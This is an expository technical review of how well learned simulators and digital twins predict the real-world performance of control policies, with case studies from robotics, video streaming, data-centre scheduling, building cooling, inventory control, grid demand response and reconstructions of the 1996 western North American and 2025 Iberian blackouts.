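The experiment tested three policies on two tasks, placing a block in a bowl and placing two pieces of fruit on a plate, with 15 trials per policy and task. The simulation ranked the policies correctly on both tasks (r = 0.98 and 0.99), but with only three policies, a random order would be right one time in six on each task. Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones in five of the six comparisons and equal in the sixth. One trial in 15 is about 7 points, so each gap amounts to only one or two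 trials. The consistent direction of the gaps is better evidence of a bias than any single gap.

A simulator that overestimates a policy's performance is more dangerous than one that underestimates it, because the error may let through a policy that fails in service rather than rule out one that would have worked. Several learned video simulators have overestimated performance.

### Learned video simulators

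A *learned video simulator* is a neural network that generates the next camera images from the latest ones and the robot's next movements. It contains no hand-written physics. The policy responds to the generated images with new movements, which the simulator takes as its next input, so the test runs in a closed loop.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a simulator that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team built from its video generator, Veo. The team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and checked the simulator's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but understated their success rates.

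The team then edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and recreated the same scenes on real tables. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most. Across these conditions, r was 0.86 and MMRV was 0.06. In the videos, the robot often reached for a familiar banana when told to pick up an unfamiliar brush, which suggests a cause of the failures.

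The team also used edited scenes to look for unsafe behaviour without putting people or fragile objects at risk. It then reproduced some of the cases it found on real robots.

Zbinden and colleagues trained a video simulator on recordings from a surgical robot. They tested three policy designs, each at half and full training, on four suturing tasks, with ten real runs per policy and task. Simulated and real success rates were correlated (r = 0.72), but the simulator overstated success by 14 percentage points on average. When they trained it only on recordings without failures, it overstated success by 32.5 points. In some generated videos, a needle jumped into a gripper that had missed it.

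MMRV hardly differed between the two versions, at 0.13 with failures in the training data and 0.15 without. A developer who checked only the rankings could have missed how much the version trained without failures overestimated the policies' success. The logs of a well-run plant also contain few failures, so a twin fitted to them may simulate recoveries that the real plant would not make.

Other video simulators have overestimated how well policies perform. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, found slightly inflated scores on three of four tasks. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that baseline video simulators tended to show failed grasps as successful, especially where policies rarely succeeded. Because the Veo simulator was instead too pessimistic, no single correction will work for all of them.

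Some very high correlations come from easier tests. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an r of 0.98 for six policies, each run in the same 90 sessions, but its simulator received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the policy never had to respond to a generated image. *RoboWorld* (2026) does have its eight policies respond to generated images, and finds that agreement with the real rankings improves as the number of trials grows. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranks eight policies perfectly, but the ranking it matches comes from another simulator. In *H2RBench*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report an r of 0.89 after training separate policies for simulation and for the real robot, which supports using the simulator to compare training methods more than to test any one policy.

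### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

If a simulator's bias is unknown, a few real trials can measure it. Badithela and colleagues do this with a method called SureSim. The engineer draws a large set of scenarios at random, simulates all of them, and runs a randomly chosen few on the real robot as well. The estimate of real success is

estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired runs

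Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated scenarios. In the 50 scenarios that the engineer also ran for real, it succeeded 72% of the time in simulation and 60% in reality. The correction is −12 points, so the estimated real success rate is 58%. This is lower than the 60% from the real trials alone because those 50 scenarios were a little easier than average.

Badithela and colleagues compute a confidence interval with a method that is valid for any number of trials and requires only that the scores have known limits. A poor simulator widens the interval but does not make it invalid.

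With unlimited simulated runs, the only remaining uncertainty is in the correction. If real and simulated scores vary by the same amount, then

variance of the correction ÷ variance with real trials alone = 2(1 − c)

where c is the correlation between real and simulated scores in matching scenarios. The simulator therefore helps only if c is above 0.5. This correlation is across scenarios for one policy, whereas the r in the earlier comparisons is across policies. A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still be unable to predict which scenarios a given policy will fail.

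Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials, 700 extra simulated ones and a correlation of 0.72, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.160. Reaching that width without simulation would have required more real trials, and the method saved over 25% of that total. With a second policy and a correlation of 0.59, it saved more than 20%. When they removed the hardest starting position from the second test, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator gave no benefit. The simulator could distinguish hard positions from easy ones but not predict the smaller differences that remained.

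The guarantee depends on drawing all the scenarios from the conditions in which the policy will be used. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this because there is no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models. They took their extra simulated objects from a separate library of more than 2,000.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, describe an alternative that needs no matched pairs. As real results arrive, the method places mathematical bets against each possible value of the real average. The simulators' predicted averages and spreads determine the size of the bets. A value stays in the interval until the bets against it have won enough to rule it out. The interval remains valid however bad the simulators are, and the engineer can stop after any number of real trials. They demonstrate the method on synthetic examples.

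### How far this carries to grids and data centres

An operator has only one grid or cooling plant, so it has to test policies one after another, and the weather and load change between tests. If each trial took a day, the 1,115 real trials in the three-simulator comparison would take about three years. In that time, the equipment would age and the twin would need recalibrating.

Roboticists have to match the starting states of real and simulated runs by hand, but a twin with a live data link can copy the plant's measured state automatically. After each real day, the engineer can rerun the policy in the twin from that day's starting state, with the recorded weather and load, to get a matched pair of real and simulated runs.

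The scarcity of failures is harder to overcome. If every policy keeps a server room within its limits on every real day, all the real success rates are 100%, so Pearson and rank correlation are undefined and MMRV is zero whatever the simulator predicts. The engineer would have to compare a continuous quantity instead, such as how many degrees the hottest rack stayed below its limit. This comparison can show whether the twin predicts ordinary variation, but not whether it predicts what happens beyond the limit.

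Combining real and simulated trials does not remove this difficulty. If the twin and the plant both pass all of 60 paired trials, the plant could still, by the rule of three, fail in up to about 5% of the scenarios that the twin passes. Extra simulated runs cannot lower that bound. The method also requires real trials chosen at random from all the conditions of interest. If the operator permits trials only on mild days, they will not show the twin's bias in other weather.

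The robot trials also omit many of the difficulties of grids and data centres. They are short, and the perturbation is usually present from the start, so they provide little evidence about slow drift or cascades. Many of the errors come from unrealistic images and contact between objects, which hardly matter to a cooling controller that reads temperatures. A rank correlation of 0.88 for a robot simulator therefore can't be assumed to apply to a cooling twin. Even within robotics, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a modelling error.

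The comparison of failure patterns is easier to transfer, because an operator can start with small disturbances. On a cool night with spare capacity, engineers could slow a pump, raise the setpoint by a degree and switch off a fan, one at a time, and check whether the twin predicts the size of each effect as well as how the effects rank. These live trials could expose a twin with the wrong sensitivities before anyone relied on it, but a twin that passed could still be wrong near full capacity.

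## Live trials and operating records

A video service can run several policies at once on thousands of users, which the operator of a single cooling plant cannot do, and a failure only freezes a user's picture. Streaming therefore offers some of the clearest comparisons between simulated forecasts and live results.

### Puffer's randomised trial

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks a few seconds long and stores every chunk in several versions, from small, blurry files to large, sharp ones. An *adaptive bitrate* policy chooses which version of the next chunk to send. The player holds a few seconds of video in a buffer, and if chunks arrive more slowly than they play, the buffer empties and the video stalls. The bottleneck is the user's connection, whose capacity the policy cannot observe directly.

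*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial on Puffer, a free Stanford University website that streams live television. Puffer assigned each visit at random to one of five policies without telling the user which. The trial ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of video. Picture quality in the table is a score, in decibels, for similarity to the original.

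| Policy | Method | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Plans ahead, with a neural network trained on Puffer's own data to predict sending times | 0.13% | 16.64 |
| MPC-HM | Plans ahead, using an average of recent speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| BBA | Simple rule based on how full the buffer is | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| Pensieve | Neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator | 0.17% | 16.26 |
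| RobustMPC-HM | More cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 |

Pensieve's developers had reported gains of 12% to 25% over earlier methods. Yan and colleagues also ran the policies in an emulator, where real streaming software sends video over a simulated network, with link capacities based on recordings of American broadband connections. Pensieve stalled less than any other policy in the emulator. With real users, it stalled slightly less than BBA, but the difference was within the margin of error, and its picture quality was 0.3 decibels lower.

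A version of Fugu trained in the emulator did far worse with real users than every other policy, including the ordinary Fugu. The two versions differed in their training data, so the gap between them is strong evidence that the emulator left out something important.

Unrepresentative recordings only partly explain Pensieve's poor results. Yan and colleagues retrained it on network recordings from Puffer and tested it in a month-long comparison covering 244,028 streams in early 2020. It improved, but remained significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. Pensieve was at a disadvantage because it aims for a high bitrate and did not receive the quality scores that the other policies used, but its average bitrate was also lower than BBA's.

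*Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes Facebook's test of a similar learned policy on its own video platform. An earlier draft of *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) put the gain in bitrate at 1.6%. Even with 30 million streams, the test detected no change in stalling beyond statistical noise.

Live trials need this much data because stalls are rare and very uneven. Only 4% of Puffer's streams stalled. Even with a year of video for each policy, a 20% improvement in stalling could be due to chance. An emulator avoids this noise by giving every policy the same network conditions, but more runs cannot correct an error in those conditions.

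Puffer also provides some evidence about drift. Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu's predictor every day, compared it with versions up to 11 months old across 490,596 streams, and found no benefit from the retraining. A policy does not necessarily degrade quickly, although Puffer's users may have changed little in that time.

### Why replaying a recording can mislead

Many simulators replay a recording, or *trace*, of the outside world while a new policy makes the decisions. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) shows that this method gives wrong results when the policy in use during the recording influenced what was recorded.

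A streaming log contains the speed at which each chunk arrived, which depends partly on the size of the chunk. A connection takes time to reach full speed, so small chunks record lower speeds than large ones. A typical simulator ignores this and updates the buffer with

new buffer = max(0, old buffer − chunk size ÷ recorded speed) + chunk length

where the buffer and the chunk length are in seconds of video. Suppose a connection takes 0.2 seconds to start and then carries 10 megabits a second. The old policy sent a chunk of 1 megabit, which took 0.3 seconds, so the log shows a speed of 3.3 megabits a second. The new policy would send 8 megabits. In reality this would take 1 second, but the simulator divides 8 by 3.3 and gets 2.4 seconds. If each chunk holds 2 seconds of video, the real buffer would grow by 1 second, while the simulated one shrinks by 0.4 seconds. Replay thus makes a good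 policy look as if it will stall.

CausalSim tries to recover the hidden state of the network and replay it. It uses data from a trial like Puffer's, in which users were randomly assigned to policies.

1. A neural network estimates the hidden conditions from the size of each chunk and the speed at which it arrived.
2. Another network tries to guess from this estimate which policy was in charge. Because the assignment was random, the true conditions had nothing to do with the policy. Training therefore adjusts the estimate until the guesses are no better than chance.
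3. A third network predicts what would have happened to a different chunk under the same conditions.

Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim on more than 230,000 Puffer sessions from July 2020 to June 2021. They left out one policy's data and predicted its stall rate from data on the other four. CausalSim's errors ranged from 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for plain replay and 29% to 187% for an ordinary neural-network simulator. However, CausalSim ranked two policies with nearly equal results in the wrong order.

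They then used CausalSim to improve BOLA1, a hand-written policy that had stalled 82% more than BBA on Puffer. They tried more than 150 settings in two days of simulation and deployed one. The table compares the forecasts with the live result.

| Source | Stall rate of the new version, relative to BBA |
|---|---|
| Plain replay | 1.34 |
| CausalSim | 0.63 |
| Live users | 0.70 |

Replay predicted a change in the wrong direction, so an engineer who relied on it would have rejected an improvement. CausalSim's prediction was slightly optimistic, as often happens when someone picks the best of many simulated candidates. The comparison is less exact than it appears, because Puffer's users had changed between the two periods, and Alomar and colleagues consider only the ratio between policies comparable. They could also deploy only one version. BOLA1 has just two adjustable settings, so the result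 is better evidence about the simulator than about neural-network policies.

Replay is sound when the policy cannot affect the recorded quantity. A cooling controller does not change the weather, so a tester can safely replay last summer's temperatures. The computing load is safe to replay only if nobody throttled the servers when they got hot. The temperature of the water returning to the chillers is never safe to replay, because it reflects the old controller's choices. Replay also does less harm when the new policy acts much like the old one. In about 30% of Alomar and colleagues' comparisons, the ordinary neural-network simulator was slightly more accurate than CausalSim, and in those cases the two policies made similar choices.

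Later work is more cautious. *Mowgli* (2024) learns to control the sending rate of live video from the logs of an existing rule. It evaluates untried actions only where the logs hold enough data, and its developers expect to retrain it when networks behave in unfamiliar ways. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) fits simulated users to data from an old recommendation policy, then tests a new policy on 200,000 of them. The researchers report that the forecast performed strongly when compared with a live experiment, but warn that the approach cannot guarantee strong performance for new policies in general.

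### Google's scheduling rule

Google's Borg system assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, and VentureBeat calls this unused capacity "stranded resources". Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to look for a better way to assign jobs. In AlphaEvolve, language models write candidate programs and automatic tests score them. According to VentureBeat, the scores for this task came from a simulator of Google's data centres based on historical workloads.

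Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the resulting rule had been in production for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The announcement gives neither the simulator's forecast nor a control group, so it does not show how accurate the simulator was.

Replay is probably a reasonable method here because most users will submit the same jobs whichever machines run them, although some may cancel or resubmit a job that waits too long. The rule is also short, readable code, so engineers could inspect it before release, which they could not do in the same way with a large neural network. The 0.7% is an average over ordinary operation and does not measure how the rule performs when a site suddenly loses many of its machines.

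### Cooling in commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane at two sites. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the sites were a university's chiller plant, where the learned controller saved about 9% of energy, and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic, where it saved about 13%. Both figures come from A/B tests that compared the new controller with an alternative during real operation.

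The developers trained the controller on existing data because random exploration in an occupied building would be expensive and unsafe. At each step, the controller discards some candidate actions and usually picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. It occasionally tries an action whose effect is uncertain, which provides data that routine operation would not.

These results are better evidence of real savings than DCVerse's simulated 4.09% or Naug and colleagues' simulated cooling results, but they do not test a digital twin. According to the survey, a practical attraction of reinforcement learning in buildings is that nobody has to build and validate a physical model of each one, so there was no twin's forecast to compare with the savings. The survey describes the two sites as field experiments, not a lasting, widespread rollout. It does not count Google's data centre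 cooling as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because that system may have used a different kind of controller.

### Inventory at Amazon and Alibaba

Ordering stock for a warehouse is also a control problem with delays and shortages. Ordering too little loses sales, while ordering too much ties up money. In *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023), Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tested learned policies in the supply chain of what they call a large e-retailer.

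Andaz and colleagues' simulator replays past demand and prices, assuming that orders to suppliers affect neither. It cannot replay past deliveries in the same way, because those depended on what the old policy ordered. For example, a supplier with 75 units in stock could have filled an order for 50 but only part of an order for 100. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict how much of any order arrives, and in which weeks.

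One policy was trained on a simpler model, where each order arrives all at once, and another on the full delivery model. In a simulated year with the full model, these policies earned 9.6% and 17.8% more than a standard ordering rule. The company then ran three live trials, each lasting several months and covering thousands of products. The table shows changes relative to the company's existing system.

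| Trial | Delivery model used in training | Reward | Stock held | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple | No significant change | −15.2% | No significant change |
| 2 | Full | +3.5% | +11.1% | +3.4% |
| 3 | Full | +2.7% | +3.3% | +1.8% |

The live gains are much smaller than the simulated ones, but the gap may not come from errors in the simulator. The simulated year used a standard textbook rule as the baseline, whereas the live trials used the company's own, more sophisticated version. A fair test of the forecast would have used the same baseline in both.

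Two other comparisons are closer to a real test of the simulator. For trial 1, Andaz and colleagues simulated the effect on stock levels and found that the measured effect lay within the simulator's confidence interval. They did not report the same check for reward, which matters more to the business. For trial 3, they chose a policy that held about as much stock as the existing system in simulation. In the trial, it held 3.3% more.

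They also checked whether the delivery model became less accurate once the learned policy was placing the orders. Its errors were similar for both groups of products. One of ten comparisons of arrival times showed a statistically significant difference, but if the comparisons were independent, at least one would do so by chance about 40% of the time. This check is useful for any twin because it measures the model's accuracy under the conditions the new policy creates.

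*DeepStock* (2026) reverses the usual comparison by setting Alibaba's real results for April 2025, when a learned inventory policy was already in wide use, against a simulation of what the old algorithm would have done. Under the learned policy, stock turned over one day faster for international products and two days faster for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in how often products ran out. Alibaba estimates that this cut its stock by 350 million RMB, out of an assumed 5 billion. Any error in the simulation of the old algorithm would appear as an effect of the new policy. An earlier study in July 2024 found a larger improvement, but on products that the paper describes as cherry-picked.

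### Real hardware under imitated stress

Unlike these trials, one in London deliberately imposed a shortage. *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (TD World, March 2026) reports that National Grid and its partners, including the software company Emerald AI and the chip maker NVIDIA, used Emerald AI's software to control the power use of 96 graphics processors in a working data centre. Over several days, they sent the software more than 200 simulated grid events. It cut demand by up to 40% without interrupting key computing tasks, and by about 30% within 30 seconds in one test of a stressed grid.

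The trial reduced power on real hardware during a staged emergency. It therefore tested parts of the system that simulators often idealise, such as the delay between a command and the fall in power. It could not test what happens when the grid is in trouble, for instance if a voltage dip disturbs the cooling or many data centres respond to the same signal at once.

The published figure of "up to 40%" is the largest cut, but a grid operator needs to plan around the smallest cut the software can reliably deliver. If all of 200 independent events had met their targets, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1.5%. However, TD World does not give the number of misses, and tests on one cluster over a few days are not fully independent. Many of the events must also have been short, since even a full week would allow an average of only about 50 minutes each. Postponed work has little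 time to build up in 50 minutes, so long events need separate tests, although TD World says the system sustained some reductions for extended periods.

### Shadow mode, staged release and fallback control

Operators can introduce a policy gradually, and each step provides different evidence. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence for buildings. At first, a twin only monitors the plant while the existing system keeps full control. Later, the twin suggests new setpoints, which the existing control loops carry out.

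A trial in *shadow mode*, where the policy receives live data but only logs its proposed actions, can reveal missing sensor readings, slow calculations and absurd proposals that never appeared in the simulator. It can also show how often the policy disagrees with the operators, but not which of them is right. As with old logs, the readings reflect only the operators' choices, so the policy's own mistakes cannot build up. A policy could therefore look sensible through a year of shadow mode and still fail soon after it takes control.

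In a *staged release*, the policy first controls only a small part of the system. This shows how the policy and the real system affect each other, especially if the operator randomly chooses which users, products or halls the policy controls. An operator with only one plant can alternate controllers from day to day, but has to account for heat left over from the previous day.

A small release may not reveal a shortage that appears only at full scale. Suppose 20 server halls at a site share the same chillers, and the new policy makes each hall draw 10% more chilled water on hot afternoons. If one hall uses the policy, total demand rises by 0.5%, which the chillers can easily supply. If all 20 use it, total demand rises by 10% and may exceed the chillers' capacity. A digital twin could reveal this shortage before the full release if it models the shared chillers correctly.

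*Fallback control* switches to a simpler controller when the policy goes outside agreed limits or its data stop arriving. This makes a live trial safer, but the results then describe the combination rather than the policy alone. If a room stays below its limit all year and the fallback took over on 12 days, the absence of breaches is partly due to the fallback. The 12 handovers are more informative about the policy, though they do not show whether it would have failed. Engineers can save the state of the room at each handover and run the twin from there with the policy still in control. This gives a forecast of what the policy would have done, but there is no real outcome to compare it with.

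### Why records seldom include severe stress

Operating records from plants and grids also rarely show how a policy performs in the severe cases that stress tests mainly address, because people intervene before conditions become dangerous.

Operator takeovers also bias the records that do exist. Suppose a site has ten dangerous afternoons in a summer, and the operators take over on the seven that look worst. The log then shows the learned policy handling only the three mildest. If the operators have to shed load on some of the other seven, a simple comparison will suggest that the policy handles stress better than they do. More years of such records would add data about ordinary days and mild trouble, but the policy could reach its tenth year in service without ever having controlled the plant through a severe heatwave.

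## Simulations checked against real blackouts and outages

Engineers can test a simulator against records of past blackouts, even when human operators and conventional controls were running the grid rather than a learned policy. They set the simulator to the recorded state just before the trouble began, feed in the recorded events, and see whether the failure follows.

The test is harder if the tester feeds in fewer of the events. For the Google Cloud outage in the Netherlands, feeding in both the grid fault and the cooling failure would show only whether the twin's room gets hot without cooling. The tester should run the existing model before repairing it. The test should also include disturbances that the real system survived, because a simulator that always collapsed would reproduce every blackout.

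### Western North America, August 1996

On 10 August 1996 the grid of western North America broke into four parts, and 7.49 million customers lost power. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt of the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal power agency in the Pacific Northwest, describe the outage in *Model Validation for the August 10,1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999).

At 15:42 a major line sagged close to a tree and tripped. Its 1,300 MW moved to other lines, loading some of them to 115% of their thermal ratings. About five minutes later two more lines failed, and 13 generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to trip because their protection malfunctioned. Power and voltage began to oscillate across the region, and the oscillations grew. The lines to California disconnected 75 seconds after the first generator tripped.

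Engineers describe such an oscillation by its damping ratio, ζ. From one swing to the next, its size changes by a factor of about

e^(−2πζ)

A negative damping ratio means that the swings grow instead of dying away. In the recordings, the ratio started near zero and fell to −7.62% by the end, when each swing was about 61% larger than the one before.

Kosterev and colleagues then simulated the event with the standard model, which combined data from the region's utilities. They matched its power flows to measurements from just before the final failures and fed in the recorded events. The simulated dip in frequency was only 60% as deep as the recorded one. The simulated oscillations died away and voltage did not decline as it had in reality, so the grid would have passed a stress test of the same events on this model.

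They made five changes to match the recordings.

1. They replaced a simplified model of the Pacific HVDC Intertie, a direct-current link to southern California, with a detailed one that included its controls.
2. They added the automatic system that raised output at three hydroelectric plants after the generators tripped. Dynamic simulations usually leave this out.
3. They stopped large steam plants from responding immediately to the fall in frequency, because real boilers can take minutes.
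4. They added the voltage controls and limits of generators on the lower Columbia River.
5. They changed the customers' demand to include electric motors, since air conditioning and irrigation made up much of the load that day.

The table compares the repaired model with the recordings.

| Stage | Frequency, recorded | Frequency, simulated | Damping, recorded | Damping, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
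| Start of the oscillations | 0.266 Hz | 0.247 Hz | 0% | 0% |
| After the plants raised output | 0.242 Hz | 0.237 Hz | −2.66% | −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz | 0.208 Hz | −7.62% | −6.35% |

The match is good, but Kosterev and colleagues chose the changes already knowing the result they had to match. Most of the changes are more credible than arbitrary tuning because they add equipment or behaviour that the standard model had left out. The change to demand is the weakest, because they made it after the other four changes had still left the model damping the oscillations too strongly.

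### A second model that fitted the same blackout

*Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* (Hauer and Dagle, 1999) reports that engineers at another company, Powertech Labs, matched the recordings about as well with a different set of changes and no motors. The two teams disagreed about the cause. BPA's engineers concluded that the direct-current link had switched between control modes and made the grid less stable. Powertech's engineers concluded that the link had made little difference and that readjusting the stabilisers on a few key generators could have prevented the oscillations.

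BPA's argument relied partly on small timing differences between recorded signals. The recording system could delay one channel by up to half a second relative to the next, which at 0.23 Hz is about 41 degrees of a 360-degree cycle. Hauer and Dagle noted that, in the worst case, such delays could produce differences close to those in BPA's analysis, and they considered the link's role an open question.

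Because of this disagreement, a policy that controls the link might look valuable in BPA's model and nearly useless in Powertech's, and the 1996 recordings alone would not show which result to believe. Hauer and Dagle recommend calibrating a model against many disturbances, staged tests and the small fluctuations of ordinary operation, and rejecting physically unrealistic settings even when they fit well. After a 1977 test, engineers found a good match with unrealistic generator settings and then an equally good one with realistic settings.

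From about 1985, the earlier models predicted severe oscillations near 0.7 Hz involving northern California and Arizona, so operators limited power transfers. But the models tended to understate the slower oscillation between Canada and California that broke up the grid.

Measurements gave a better warning. The damping of the slower oscillation fell from 8.4% that morning to about 3.5% after the line failure at 15:42, below the 4% that engineers regarded as dangerous. Hauer and Dagle estimate that better tools could have given operators about six minutes' warning. A twin with a live data link might have helped, because engineers could have compared its damping with the measured value before the generators tripped.

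### Later events and the repaired model

After 1996 the western utilities began testing their power plants regularly, and BPA installed high-speed recorders at many of them. BPA's experience suggests that 60% to 70% of the models from plant owners did not accurately predict what the plants did in real disturbances (Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues, 2014, *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data*).

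Repairing the regional model after one event did not make it reliable for the next. On 4 July 2012, Arizona lost 1,700 MW of generation, a much smaller disturbance than the one in 1996. The model could not closely predict the grid's frequency or the extra power on a major transmission path until engineers recalibrated its governors, which adjust a generator's output when the frequency changes. Engineers had already revised how the model treated governors after 1996 and again in the early 2000s. In another case, simulations did not reproduce a slow recovery in voltage because the model did not represent stalled air conditioners properly.

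Models of single plants are easier to check. BPA built a model of the Columbia nuclear plant from four disturbances, then verified and recalibrated it with ten later ones. This is a better test than fitting one event, because the later disturbances were not used in the original fit.

A mismatch can also reveal a fault in the plant. In 2009 the generators at Grand Coulee, a large hydroelectric plant, responded to an oscillation differently from their model. The engineers suspected that a stabiliser had stopped working, and the plant's operator confirmed it. Retuning the model to match the generators' response would have built the fault into the model.

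### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 began with high voltage, and overloaded lines did not drive it. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and published its final report in March 2026.

Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends on *reactive power*, which moves in and out of electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. In *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026) explains that a power line does both. It produces a roughly constant amount, but absorbs an amount proportional to the square of the current. Halving the current cuts the absorption to a quarter, so a lightly loaded line pushes the voltage up.

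The table gives the main events, from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power oscillates at 0.63 Hz, mainly within Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | Power oscillates at 0.2 Hz across continental Europe |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and voltage rises |
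| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces trip, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Operators had damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. This left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage, although it stayed within its operating range. They had also switched off some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, when the voltage was low during the oscillations. They controlled the reactors by hand and had no time to reconnect them.

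Many renewable plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, so the reactive power they absorbed depended on their output and did not respond to the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, a paper since updated to draw on the final report, give the relationship as

reactive power = output × tan(arccos(power factor))

At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of output. A cut of 500 MW therefore removes about 100 megavars (MVAr, the unit of reactive power) of absorption. The Granada trip removed another 165 MVAr. The voltage then rose at other plants, and their protection systems disconnected them too.

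When the frequency fell, automatic load shedding disconnected customers as designed. This is the standard defence against a shortage of generation, and it would have saved the town in the three-line example. Here it reduced the load on the lines again and disconnected equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose further, as Bialek describes. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), sponsored by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, also notes that load shedding can worsen overvoltage.

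### What the panel's simulations reproduced

The voltage near Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel's static models, which calculate settled states of the grid, reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of this rise, or at most a quarter.

Missing data probably contributed. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that fault records were missing, so the panel could not determine why some generating units had tripped. In the final minute, distributed wind and solar plants reduced their output by another 208 MW, some by disconnecting for unknown reasons. Operators could not observe most solar systems smaller than 1 MW.

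The panel also simulated what might have prevented the blackout. Larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, according to Power Magazine. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the report's conclusion that more inertia, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. The inertia result is probably more reliable, since it concerns the seconds after plants had begun to trip. The result about reserves depends more directly on the initial rise in voltage. If the models behind it also underestimated that rise, they may understate the reserves needed.

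Equipment also did not always follow the rules. Protection disconnected some plants at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Several conventional generators provided less voltage control than required. A digital twin built from the official requirements would have kept some of these plants connected and overestimated the voltage control available from others.

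The panel recommended checking protection settings, investigating unexpected trips during normal operation, and sharing dynamic grid models. It also recommended saving a common snapshot of the grid model immediately after a major event. Without one, investigators have to reconstruct the starting state from data that many companies hold separately.

### Rebuilding the cascade on a test grid

Albustami and Taha reproduced the mechanism on a test grid with 2,000 nodes, which is not a model of the Spanish grid. They reduced renewable output by 708 MW over 48 seconds and let the simulated protection determine which plants tripped. One plant tripped after 15.2 seconds, 14 more followed within two seconds, and the area separated from the rest of the grid 4.1 seconds after the first trip. In the real blackout, the lines to France opened 5.1 seconds after the first Badajoz trip.

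They then changed one condition at a time. The table counts the large renewable plants that tripped before separation.

| Change to the simulation | Plants tripped | Separation, seconds after the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 19.2 |
| Renewable output stays constant | 0 | None |
| Plants adjust reactive power to control voltage | 0 | None |
| Reactive power absorption continues after plants trip | 6 | 55.1 |
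| No surplus of reactive power added at the start | 4 | 40.2 |
| No overvoltage protection at the plants | 0 | 84.2 |

The fast collapse required both a surplus of reactive power and the loss of absorption each time a plant tripped. Without overvoltage protection at the plants, the area still separated after an oscillation had grown over many cycles, but it kept operating on its own. A simulator without this protection would have missed the rapid cascade and predicted a much milder outcome.

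The reconstruction shows that the proposed mechanism can cause a collapse like the Iberian one. It is weaker evidence that the model would have predicted the blackout, because Albustami and Taha had to add Iberian conditions before the simulated grid collapsed. In 57 earlier simulations with fewer of those conditions, the area never separated and no customers lost power. In the final version, a plant near Seville tripped first instead of the one near Granada, the voltage rose more slowly than in the real blackout, and generation then disconnected faster.

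### What an overload simulator would miss

Many cascade simulators mainly represent line overloads. Bialek contrasts the Iberian blackout with earlier line-tripping cascades, such as Italy's in 2003. A simulator built around overloads would miss several parts of the Iberian cascade:

- oscillations, and the reasons operators had for changing the grid in response
- the rise in voltage when lines carry less power
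- the loss of reactive power absorption when a renewable plant reduces its output or trips
- plants and rooftop solar systems that disconnect because of high voltage
- the loss of synchronism within seconds

Such a simulator could still show a power shortage if a tester entered the generator trips by hand, but it would reproduce only the consequences of the cascade and not its cause.

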